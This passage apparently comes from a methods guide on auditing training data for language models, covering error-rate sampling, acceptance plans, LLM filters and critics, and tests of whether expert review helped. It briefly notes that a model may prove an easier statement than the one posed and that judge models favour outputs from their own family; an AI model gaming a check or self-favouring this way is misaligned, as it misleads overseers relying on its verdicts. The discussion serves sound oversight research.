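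Reviewers who rely on a reference answer will tend to approve its mistakes. Answers to exam questions are probably quite reliable, but other reference answers can be poor. In an audit for *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician rated 44% of the reference answers in 241 records fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong.

If the senior expert read all 1,050 responses in 10 hours, each one took an average of 34 seconds. That might be enough time to compare a response with its reference, but not to look up a dose. It is unclear whether the expert read them all, because the 2025 paper describes this person as overseeing the three reviewers, while an appendix to the 2024 version describes the same 10 hours as the verification itself. The pace was apparently normal for the project. In a later evaluation, six health professionals each rated about 550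 model answers in roughly six hours, or about 39 seconds per answer.

A low error rate in DoctorFLAN is still plausible, because GPT-4 had a reference answer to work from. The audit is decent evidence that GPT-4's responses rarely contradicted their references, but weaker evidence that the responses were medically correct.

A larger sample does not help if reviewers miss errors or apply a loose standard. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports conflicting error rates for TACRED, a dataset of sentences labeled with the relationships they describe. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later read the whole dataset and found a rate of 23.9%. Sampling error alone could explain a true rate between roughly 4% and 10%, so most of the gap must have another cause. A third group had estimated a rate of around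 50%, but its sample was smaller and biased.

### Synthetic advice with errors in a quarter of the answers

An audit of synthetic advice for students who want to study abroad had a very different result. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had written the 2,676 conversations in 2024 from templates that combined countries, universities and degrees, and some of the combinations were programs that don't exist. The developer drew 40 training answers at random and had a Claude model look for factual errors, with an outside source for each disputed claim. It found clear errors in 11 answers (27.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 43%). Including less certain errors raised the total to 16 answers (40%).

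One training answer stated that international students may be eligible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after 12 months in the country. They generally are not, and their visas require them to buy private cover. A model tuned on this data made the same mistake, but with a six-month waiting period.

No human checked the language model's verdicts, so the rate could be too high or too low. If a reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags a share *a* of the correct ones, the share it flags is *f* = *rp* + *a*(1 − *p*). Solving for the true error rate gives

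$$p = \frac{f - a}{r - a}$$

With a recall (*r*) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (*a*) of 10%, the true rate would be 25%, close to the reported figure. With a recall of 60% and no false alarms, it would be 46%. A developer could estimate *r* and *a* by having an expert check a few hundred of the model's verdicts, including verdicts on answers it passed.

The comparison with DoctorFLAN shows that rejecting a bad dataset can take far fewer examples than showing that a dataset has a very low error rate. If the language model's review was roughly right, 40 answers were enough to reject the student data, because even the low end of the interval is far above any reasonable limit for advice. For DoctorFLAN, 1,050 clean examples would not be enough to show an error rate below 0.2%, even with perfect reviewers and a truly random sample. The comparison does not show that one audit was careful and the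 other careless, because a comparatively weak model wrote the student advice without reference answers and the reviewers were of different kinds.

Audits of other medical data have found error rates between these two. For *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of how well models understand medical audio, two health professionals checked 145 synthetic question-and-answer pairs. They rejected 4.8% and asked for minor revisions to another 22.8%. With a sample that small, the true rejection rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

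### Choosing the sample size

Developers seldom calculate how many examples they need to check. Of the 80 error rates in the survey that describes TACRED, 64 came from a sample. The median sample was 200 examples, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Ten errors in 200 examples give an estimated error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. The survey recommends reading at least 500 examples, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

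A better starting point is the highest error rate the developer can tolerate, which depends on how errors of that kind would affect the model. The table below shows how many randomly chosen examples reviewers must read for each rate. If the sample passes, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below that limit.

| Highest tolerable error rate | No errors allowed, perfect recall | No errors allowed, 60% recall | Up to five errors allowed, perfect recall |
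|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 208 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 | 523 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,049 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 10,511 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dataset. A sample of 299 gives almost the same assurance about 50,000 examples as about five million. For batches of about 1,000, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends an exact calculation that accounts for reviewers never reading the same example twice. It usually gives a somewhat smaller sample.

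The samples in the second column are quick to read, but many good datasets will fail the check. If the limit is 2% and the true error rate is only 0.5%, a dataset has a 47% chance of passing with a sample of 149 examples and no errors allowed, compared with 95% for a sample of 523 and up to five errors allowed. A developer who expects to find a few errors should therefore use the larger sample.

### Sampling by topic, source and risk

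A single random sample will contain few examples from small topics, even if those topics are the most dangerous. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the dataset into groups and drawing from each. The developer can then take extra examples from high-risk groups, such as drug doses. Each group needs enough examples to support its own conclusion. The reviewer for *StethoLM* (2026), a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, read ten instruction pairs from each of seven tasks. If all ten pairs from a task are correct, the task's error rate could still be as high as 26%.

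After oversampling some groups, the developer has to reweight the results by the size of each group:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

*N<sub>h</sub>* is the number of examples in group *h*, *N* is the size of the whole dataset, and *p̂<sub>h</sub>* is the error rate in the sample from that group. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, took 200 examples from each part of a medical dataset and had language models look for errors. One of the models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, flagged factual errors at these rates:

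| Part of the dataset | Number of examples | Flagged for factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Public medical questions | 195,538 | 5.0% |
| Synthetic questions modeled on them | 184,540 | 9.5% |
| Questions generated from clinical guidelines | 129,767 | 14.0% |
| Synthetic patient cases | 24,043 | 26.0% |

The simple average of the four rates is 13.6%, but patient cases make up a quarter of the sample and less than 5% of the dataset. Weighting the rates by share of the dataset lowers the average to 9.7%, plus or minus about two points. That margin covers only sampling error. A second model flagged just 8% of the patient cases, so the choice of judge mattered more than the sampling.

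Examples from one source often share the same error, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. The guideline questions came from about 14,000 documents, with roughly ten questions each. If reviewers read *m* questions from each document and the errors within a document have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, reading all ten questions from 30 guidelines is worth about 107 independent questions, not 300. Reviewers should instead read one question from each of 300 guidelines. The same applies to data built from templates.

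Within each group, the sample has to be random. Klie and colleagues warn against estimating an error rate from examples that a program has flagged as suspicious. Such programs are good at finding errors to fix, but the examples they flag aren't typical of the dataset.

Even a well-designed sample can miss a small cluster of errors. If 88 of DoctorFLAN's 92,326 examples contained the same wrong claim about one drug, a random sample of 1,050 would have a 37% chance of missing all of them. Searching for every example that mentions a high-risk drug would be a better way to find such mistakes.

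### Deciding in advance what triggers a full review

Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. Before anyone reads the sample, the developer sets the number of errors that will lead to rejection. Otherwise, a developer who has already paid for the data may be tempted to explain away errors above the limit, or to keep drawing samples until one passes.

Suppose a developer will tolerate an error rate of up to 2% in a set of medical advice, and reviewers caught 60% of planted errors in a test. If the dataset's error rate were 2%, the reviewers would notice errors in only 1.2% of examples. They would need to read 874 examples, and the dataset would pass if they found five errors or fewer. Otherwise, the developer would have experts read the whole dataset or, if that cost too much, reject it. A separate rule for critical errors also makes sense. One dangerous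 dose could trigger a review of every example about that drug, even if the dataset as a whole passed.

Reviewers can often stop early. A sixth error means the dataset has failed, so they need not read the rest unless the developer also wants to estimate the error rate. Klie and colleagues describe a two-stage plan. Reviewers read 144 examples, accept the batch if they find three errors or fewer, and reject it if they find more than nine. Otherwise they read another 144 and accept the batch if the total is nine or fewer. In the most efficient plans, reviewers reconsider the decision after every example. In simulations on a set of labeled sentences with an error rate of 6.4%, this kind of plan needed 98 examples on average, compared with 278 for a fixed sample. The saving is smaller when the true error rate is close to the limit.

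A failed audit can also lead the developer to change how it produces the data. In an early version of the MeditronFO data, a clinician rejected 10 of 60 examples and found factual errors in six. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then regenerated answers that had been cut off and removed multiple-choice questions for which a model never reached the expected answer in eight attempts. They screened the new version with language models but did not report a second clinician audit, so it is hard to tell how much the error rate fell. After changing the data, a developer should have the same kind of reviewer read a fresh random sample, because rereading the old one would mostly confirm that the errors already found were gone.

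Full review of a very large dataset is possible with enough people. For *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) had 160 physicians spend two months reviewing 362,130 candidate question-and-answer pairs with written reasoning. They kept 311,088, each approved by at least two licensed clinicians. If the physicians worked full-time, they could have spent about five minutes on each approval, far longer than the 34 seconds in the DoctorFLAN review. But nearly half of the physicians were first- or second-year residents, so a developer copying this approach would still need to measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

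## Using language models to screen data and assist reviewers

Many datasets are too large for even a team like SafeMed-R1's 160 physicians to review. A language model can read hundreds of thousands of pairs in days at a small fraction of the cost. The developer has to decide which judgments to leave to the model, and three arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Who makes the final decision | Where it fits |
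|---|---|---|
| A model filters the data before experts see it | The model, for everything it discards | Large synthetic datasets, where a discarded pair is cheap to replace |
| A model points out possible errors and an expert judges them | The expert | Medical, legal and other high-risk data, if experts have time to read every flagged pair |
| Experts label a sample, and the developer calibrates a filter against their labels | The filter, with an error rate that the developer has measured | Large datasets that have to meet a specialist standard |

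### Filtering by score

The simplest filter asks a model to grade each pair. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the response in every Alpaca pair from 0 to 5 and explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 pairs that scored at least 4.5. People then compared a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on these pairs with one tuned on all of Alpaca. The model tuned on the filtered data won on 63 of 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

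The filter almost certainly did not measure accuracy. It rejected 82% of the pairs, while the Huawei linguists who reviewed part of the same dataset found errors of fact or substance in between 3% and 15% of the pairs they judged. Even if they missed many errors, most of the discarded responses were probably correct. ChatGPT seems to have marked down short or plain answers, which would also explain why people liked the resulting model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the models tuned on the filtered data scored about two points lower than those tuned on the full dataset.

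The threshold also matters. At 4.0 instead of 4.5, the filter kept about 39,000 pairs, and the model tuned on them was roughly as good as the original Alpaca.

AlpaGasus is the usual example of a filter that damages a whole category. It kept 85 of 718 programming pairs, while the average rate would have kept about 127. Chen and colleagues blame this loss for the model's failure to beat Alpaca at programming. But their own results on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, show little sign of harm, since the filtered models scored slightly higher than the unfiltered ones.

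The risk is greater for small categories. If a medical dataset has 40 pairs about a rare disease and the filter removes 82% of all pairs, about seven will remain, or none if the judge gives low scores to the cautious way physicians write about that disease. Before deleting anything, a developer should compare rejection rates by subject and have an expert read a random sample of the rejected pairs in any subject with an unusually high rate.

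### Filtering by confidence

A language model is little use for screening data if it gives most answers the same score. *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 gave a right and a wrong answer to the same question a score of 4. The paper's alternative method has the model answer the question several times, and a program checks whether those answers agree in meaning with the response in the dataset. The model also states how sure it is that the response is correct, and the program combines both results into a confidence between 0 and 1.

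For example, a response in the dataset might say that a patient can stop metoprolol without first reducing the dose. If the model recommends a gradual reduction in nine of its ten attempts, the response gets a low confidence score, and the developer can reject it or send it to an expert.

To test the method, Chen and Mueller corrupted 20% of the examples in three datasets by swapping answers between emails or replacing the right answer with a random sentence from the passage. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on different halves of each dataset.

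| Training data | Questions about Wikipedia passages (% correct) | Emails (% correct) | Questions that need counting or arithmetic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 64.5 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| A random half | 62.9 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| The half with the highest scores | 78.4 | 39.7 | 73.0 |
| The half with the highest confidence | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Both filters clearly helped on the two sets of questions. Chen and Mueller write that confidence matched or beat scoring on every dataset, but it was slightly behind in the last column. Both have ties to Cleanlab, which sells data-cleaning tools. In the same column, throwing away half the data at random raised accuracy by eight points, so differences of a few points between the filters may mean little. The planted errors were also crude, since a random sentence is much easier to detect than a plausible wrong dose.

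Filtering out half the data when only a fifth is bad discards at least three eighths of the good examples. A developer who needs those examples can instead use the same confidence scores to decide which pairs experts should read first.

The method's main weakness is that low confidence can mean the response is wrong or the model lacks the information to answer. A pharmacist's correct statement about a drug approved last month would look much like an error. Training on such facts can cause a model to hallucinate, so flagging them is useful, but the pharmacist should decide what to do with them. The problem is worse when the model has learned a popular misconception, because it will repeat the misconception in all ten attempts and the wrong response will receive high confidence.

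### Calibrating a filter on human labels

A developer can measure how often a filter is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs. The makers of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Swiss public institutions, did this in 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers labeled a subset of the data and the team used those labels to compare several candidate classifiers. The chosen classifier, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, labeled the rest.

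The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), has the figures. The classifier sorted prompts by whether they were ideologically controversial, and it agreed with 73% of 800 human labels. The developers didn't delete the controversial prompts but used a separate method to score the responses to them. (Coles and colleagues place this work in the supervised fine-tuning stage, while the technical report places it in the preference training that followed.)

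The classifier was 73% accurate, but the question was so vague that two volunteers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, and no classifier could have scored very high. That accuracy may be acceptable for sorting prompts between two methods, but not for deleting medical advice, because the filter would be wrong about more than one pair in four. The volunteers worked at two Swiss universities and were not experts in the subject of the prompts, so Apertus is a good example of the procedure but provides little evidence about expert labels.

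The procedure also lets the developer choose the filter's threshold deliberately. Suppose experts label 500 random pairs from a dataset of 100,000 and find 50 bad ones. The developer tries the filter at two thresholds.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pairs flagged in the sample | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Good pairs flagged in the sample | 90 of 450 | 9 of 450 |
| Pairs flagged in the whole dataset | 26,000 | 6,800 |
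| Error rate of what remains | 2.7% | 5.4% |

If the pairs are easy to replace, the developer can use the strict setting and delete all 26,000 flagged pairs, including 18,000 good ones. If experts are going to read the flagged pairs, the lenient setting gives them a quarter of the work, and nearly three of every four pairs they read will be bad. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 50 bad pairs, so the strict filter's true recall could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A developer who tries many models and prompts should also keep some expert labels back for a final test, since the labels used to choose the best combination will overstate its performance.

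Calibration only works if the labels are consistent. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models, warns that when experts apply a guideline differently, both their labels and the test of the judge are unreliable. It recommends screening the guideline for common gaps before labeling starts.

Models can help to find those gaps. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, using an early draft of the guidelines. For each remark they measured disagreement as

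$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of models that chose label *c* and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ. A five-to-one split gives 0.25 and a three-three split gives 0.39.

Experts then labeled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their reasons, which a language model used to rewrite the guidelines. With the new guidelines, the models agreed with expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% using guidelines that two experts had refined over six months. The guidelines were worse when experts only edited a model's proposed changes than when they labeled cases and gave reasons. Guidelines revised automatically, without expert input, did worse than the first draft.

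This suggests that experts contribute most when they make the hard decisions themselves and let a model write up the rules. But the models still differed from the experts on about a third of the remarks. The disputed cases also exclude any remark on which all six models make the same mistake.

### Pointing out errors for an expert to judge

The best-known test of a model as a reviewer's assistant is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and comments on specific passages. In one published example, the task was to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those letters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this bug, but it also criticized the code for opening files only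 for reading, although the task didn't require anything else.

In the main test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python and about 50 minutes per item, and they could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

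The comparison was slightly unfair to the models because contractors had tried to plant bugs that a model critic would sometimes miss. CriticGPT did have the advantage of having trained on bugs of the same kind, but ordinary ChatGPT beat the contractors without that training.

McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, because they didn't know particular Python libraries. They add that better human reviewers surely exist. Five years of Python experience is a general qualification, and a specialist in the relevant library might have done much better, so the experiment shows more about experienced generalists than about domain experts.

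The models' disadvantage was false alarms. McAleese and colleagues plot the rates of invented bugs and trivial complaints without giving figures. Their plots show that human reviewers made the fewest such comments, ordinary ChatGPT made the most, and CriticGPT fell in between. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the combined reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms.

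Newer critics still have this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists rate human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 92% of the best human reviewer's comments to be correct. The AI reviewers' accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower, but they raised more significant issues. That is probably a good trade for a developer with an expert available to dismiss the bad comments.

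### Auditing data that people had already approved

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. The audit found hundreds of errors in all. When second contractors reread "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

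A developer who can pay for 1,000 rereadings might therefore find about 240 bad answers by following the critic, compared with 60 by choosing at random. The 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT had flagged, so it isn't the error rate of the whole dataset. The contractors read the criticism before judging the answers, so persuasion may explain some of the difference. The researchers did not retrain ChatGPT to see whether fixing these answers improved it.

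Later medical studies tested the same idea with better models and real specialists. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a collection of patient notes with questions such as "What is the patient's HAS-BLED score?" (a measure of bleeding risk). GPT-4 had helped produce the reference answers.

The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test answers five times, with web search. They counted an answer as suspect if at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful fault. The same model then recalculated each score from the patient's notes without seeing the original answer. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases in which the old and new answers differed most. In most of these cases, they saw neither answer.

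At least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In 50 of the worst disagreements, the physicians agreed with 20% of the original answers and 74% of the new ones. These percentages don't describe the whole collection, but they show why the physicians' review matters. If Ye and colleagues had accepted the model's corrections without it, about 13 of those 50 answers would have been wrong.

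They also trained a model by reinforcement learning on the recalculated answers, and it scored 13.5 points higher on physician-labeled cases than a model trained on the original answers. Physicians had not checked the recalculated answers used for training, so the gain came from replacing a weaker model's work with a stronger model's. For calculations with published rules, this kind of replacement may be enough without physician review.

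*RadOnc-GPT* (2025) describes a similar check of cancer patients' records. A model disagreed with the existing label in 48 of 395 cases, and experts reviewed all 48. They found that the label was wrong in 30 and the model was wrong in 13, and they could not decide the other five. Nobody reviewed the 347 cases in which the model and label agreed, so any mistake they shared stayed in the data. Reviewing even 50 of those cases would have given some idea of how many shared mistakes remained.

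If experts can't read every flagged item, the developer can rank the items by how likely they are to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled the data, a second estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people corrected only the items most likely to be wrong. The second model usually did better when it came from a different model family than the first. Models trained on the resulting data scored within two percentage points of models trained on fully human-labeled data on most tests, with up to 90% less human work. The tasks were mostly simple, such as recognizing clothes in photographs or irony in a sentence, so the method would probably save less work on medical advice.

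### Replacing the expert

Whether a model can work without the expert depends heavily on the task. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (2024), Tseng, Chen and colleagues gave leading models the written guidelines that experts had used to label specialist texts. The same group repeated the test with newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*. The table shows the best result on each task when the models were simply asked for an answer.

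| Field | Task | Best model, 2024 (%) | Best model, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | How people and companies in a document are related | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Finance | Whether a central bank statement points to higher or lower interest rates | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Medicine | How a treatment plan relates to the patient's assessment | 71.2 | Not tested |
| Medicine | What role a passage plays in a research abstract | 79.3 | 79.5 |
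| Law | Whether a contract contains a given type of clause | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Law | What function a passage serves in a court decision | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The 2025 column leaves out two models that reason at length before answering. They gained little. Only one showed a statistically clear improvement, and on only two of the five tasks.

Tseng and colleagues describe the 2024 models as 32 to 43 percentage points behind experts on average. That overstates the gap, because it treats the experts' labels as 100% correct, and no second group of experts did the tasks. On the court decisions, a new lawyer with the same guidelines might also have scored well below 100%. Model scores on these tasks barely moved in a year, while models improved quickly at nearly everything else. This may be partly because the original experts shared conventions that they never wrote down.

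Results with current models are better but uneven. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three models judged whether answers met 552 criteria, and each agreed with a clinical expert on 93% to 95% of them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as specialists at appraising papers on microbes and cancer, while smaller models sometimes misread technical terms.

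In the clinical study, experts had probably done the hardest part by deciding what a good answer must contain. Even a 5% to 7% disagreement rate is high for a filter. If only 5% of a dataset is bad, a judge with that error rate could wrongly flag about as many good pairs as there are bad ones.

An average also hides large differences between items on a checklist. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared four recent models with a human consensus on labels for conversations with a chatbot. The models' kappas ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 on whether a message gave advice, but only from 0.17 to 0.50 on "insight". Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.85 on whether a message challenged the user, while the other three reached no more than 0.39. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a model for a label only if it matched human reliability on that label. This rule is sensible for instruction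 data too. For example, a model might check for missing units while a physician continues to check for missing warnings.

The largest general model isn't always the best choice for a narrow check. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), two small models trained for the task beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and labeling points of grammar. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends testing models again on each specialist task, which seems right given how much the results vary.

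### Mistakes that get past both the model and the expert

Adding a model to the review helps most when the model and the expert miss different errors. This can fail in three common ways.

A model used as a judge may share the mistakes of the model that generated the data. In the grammar study, GPT-5.5 accepted 99% of the explanations written by its close relative GPT-5.4 and 94% to 95% of those from the two small models. The researchers attribute the gap to favoritism, though GPT-5.4 may also have written better explanations. Chen and Mueller had untuned GPT-3.5 write replacements for suspect answers in the email dataset, then had GPT-3.5 decide which replacements were better than the originals. The model trained on the result got 6% of the emails right, compared with 43% when trained on the uncorrected data. GPT-3.5 evidently rated its own kind of answer above the kind the task required.

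Asking several models is only a partial remedy. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different companies labeled passages from privacy policies and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86). Their accuracy was 81% where human experts had been unanimous and 58% where the experts had disagreed. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text. When Tseng and colleagues let three models discuss their answers, the models reached nearly perfect agreement but still made many errors.

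Experts may also defer to the model. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs from a small trial that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors notice. OpenAI's contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they did not simply accept its output, but they added their own less often. Reviewers who start from a list of possible errors may not look for others.

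The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit avoided most of this by calculating their answers first. Reviewers of instruction pairs could record a verdict before opening the model's comments. A developer can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by mixing in a few false criticisms of pairs that experts have confirmed as correct. A reviewer who accepts 30% of these false criticisms trusts the model too much. Experts should also read some pairs that the model did not flag.

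A fluent wrong answer, such as the friendly and clear one about stopping metoprolol, can fool both the judge and a hurried expert. Having the judge extract each factual claim and look it up is safer than asking it for an overall grade.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Review is hardest when the responses come from a model that is better at the subject than the person checking them. Chen and colleagues noted in 2023 that stronger models produce more convincing wrong answers. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues argued that typical people could no longer evaluate language models consistently without help. Today's models are far stronger, and they will often be better at questions about drug metabolism than the family doctor reviewing their answers.

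Such a reviewer can still check the parts of an answer that don't require knowing more than the model does. Suppose a response says that paroxetine, an antidepressant, can raise blood levels of metoprolol severalfold, and advises the patient to stop metoprolol.

- **Sources.** The doctor can look up whether the prescribing information supports the claim about blood levels, without being able to derive it.
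- **Local facts.** The doctor knows which drugs the local health service pays for and how soon a patient can get an appointment. A model may have old information about this or none.
- **Professional norms.** Most doctors would monitor the patient's heart rate, adjust the dose or change the antidepressant before they told anyone to stop a heart drug by message.
- **Consequences.** The doctor can ask what happens if the advice is wrong. Stopping metoprolol suddenly is dangerous, so this answer needs much stronger evidence than advice to call the clinic.

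The doctor would reject this response, even though its pharmacology is right. But nobody seems to have measured how many errors experts catch this way in subjects where the model outperforms them. The doctor would probably miss an error in the finer details of the pharmacology if the response cited a real source and gave sensible advice.

When software can check an answer, it usually does so better than a person. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one right and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The contractors struggled on the hardest problems, and a model's critiques didn't help significantly. Automated tests had already identified the correct solutions. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help more because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing ones but only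 one critique of each. A stronger critic with more attempts might do better, but there is little reason to rely on one when tests are available.

In mathematics, a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof, however advanced it is. The reviewer still needs to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a model can prove a slightly different, easier statement. The reviewer also needs to check the accompanying explanation in ordinary language, since that is often what the new model will learn to write.

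Tests have similar gaps, because a program that passes every test may still fail on a case nobody thought of, and the tests themselves can be wrong. The original MedCalc-Bench answers came from scripts that always did the arithmetic correctly, but GPT-4 had sometimes misread the patient's notes, and some scripts did not follow the published scoring rules. An expert's hour is better spent checking one of those rules than checking the arithmetic, because it may correct hundreds of answers at once.

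## Testing whether the review improved the model and what it cost

Cleaning a dataset through expert review doesn't guarantee a better model. Even when the tuned model improves, something other than the corrected errors may be responsible. In the Huawei study, the experts' revisions raised the model's win rate by 4.6 percentage points, but the revisions fixed mistakes and also made answers longer. To measure the value of review, a developer has to train the same model on several versions of the same data.

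### Four versions of the training data

Suppose experts review 10,000 pairs and find 1,000 bad ones, all of which they can fix. The developer then trains four copies of one base model.

| Training data | Pairs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10,000 | The baseline |
| Bad pairs removed | 9,000 | The effect of rejecting bad pairs, compared with the random subset |
| Bad pairs corrected | 10,000 | The effect of correcting them, compared with the original data |
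| Random subset of the original data | 9,000 | The effect of having fewer pairs, compared with the original data |

Without the random subset, the developer can't tell whether a change came from removing errors or from shrinking the dataset. Shrinking the dataset can itself help or hurt. When Chen and Mueller threw away half of one dataset at random, accuracy rose by eight points. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) shows that in linear regression, a stricter checking threshold affects both how accurate the accepted responses are and how many remain, and can increase prediction error when training adjusts only part of the model. Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, so this result is a reason to control for size rather than a prediction about fine-tuning.

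If the budget allows, the developer could also train a fifth version on the same 1,000 pairs, rewritten by a language model without any experts. If this version does as well as the one trained on the experts' corrections, the developer didn't need the experts.

The developer should train all the versions with the same settings, and train each one several times, shuffling the examples differently each time. If three runs on identical data differ by two points, a two-point gain after review is little evidence that the review improved the model.

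Comparing models trained with and without expert review can take little work. In *Efficient and scalable training set generation for automated pollen monitoring*, experts spent a few hours per dataset looking through thumbnails of automatically labeled pollen images and deleting the clearly wrong labels. The researchers then trained one detector on the original labels and another of the same kind on the cleaned labels.

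*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), the source of the error-filled study-abroad advice, proposes a test that needs no extra training. The test compares how tuning affects the model on questions that closely resemble correct training pairs and on questions that resemble wrong ones. If the model gets worse mainly on the second group, the wrong pairs probably caused the decline. The paper leaves this test for future work.

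### Judging the answers

Domain experts should judge the models' answers without knowing which model produced them. These experts should not be the people who reviewed the training data, because those reviewers would tend to favor answers in their own style.

Automatic similarity measures are a poor way to test whether the review improved the model, because a model that faithfully reproduces bad data will score well. After tuning on the study-abroad data, the model's answers resembled that data more closely, but they were less reliable, and a judge preferred the untuned model more often.

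The test also has to control for length. The simplest solution is to ask reviewers to keep each correction close to the original length. The developer can also adjust for length afterwards, by fitting an equation to the judges' preferences:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,d$$

Here *P* is the chance that a judge prefers the answer from the model trained on reviewed data, and *d* is how many more words that answer has than the other model's answer. The reviewed model's advantage at equal length is *a*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.006, the reviewed model wins 69% of comparisons when its answers are 100 words longer, but would win 55% if the lengths were equal. The adjustment becomes unreliable when one model's answers are almost always longer, so it's better to control length in the training data.

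The number of test questions depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If the share of harmful answers falls from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

$$n \approx 7.8\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions per model. A fall from 30% to 6% would show up with about 36 questions, but a fall from 6% to 3% takes about 740. Giving every model the same questions lowers these numbers somewhat.

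Experts can leave most of the grading to an LLM judge if they check a sample of its verdicts. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to judge whether models' answers were safe for patients. The judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample (a kappa of 0.73). That is accurate enough to detect a large improvement, but I wouldn't trust it to detect a drop in unsafe answers from 6% to 3%.

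### Med-PaLM and its 65 examples

Google's Med-PaLM is the best-known evidence that a little expert-made data can change a model. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started with Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that had already gone through general instruction tuning. Five clinicians wrote exemplary answers to medical questions and discarded the questions they couldn't answer ideally, which left 65 examples.

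The researchers used these examples for prompt tuning rather than SFT. Prompt tuning adjusts a short sequence of numbers that the system places in front of every request, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

They then tested both models on 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. One panel of clinicians wrote answers for comparison, and nine other clinicians rated all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

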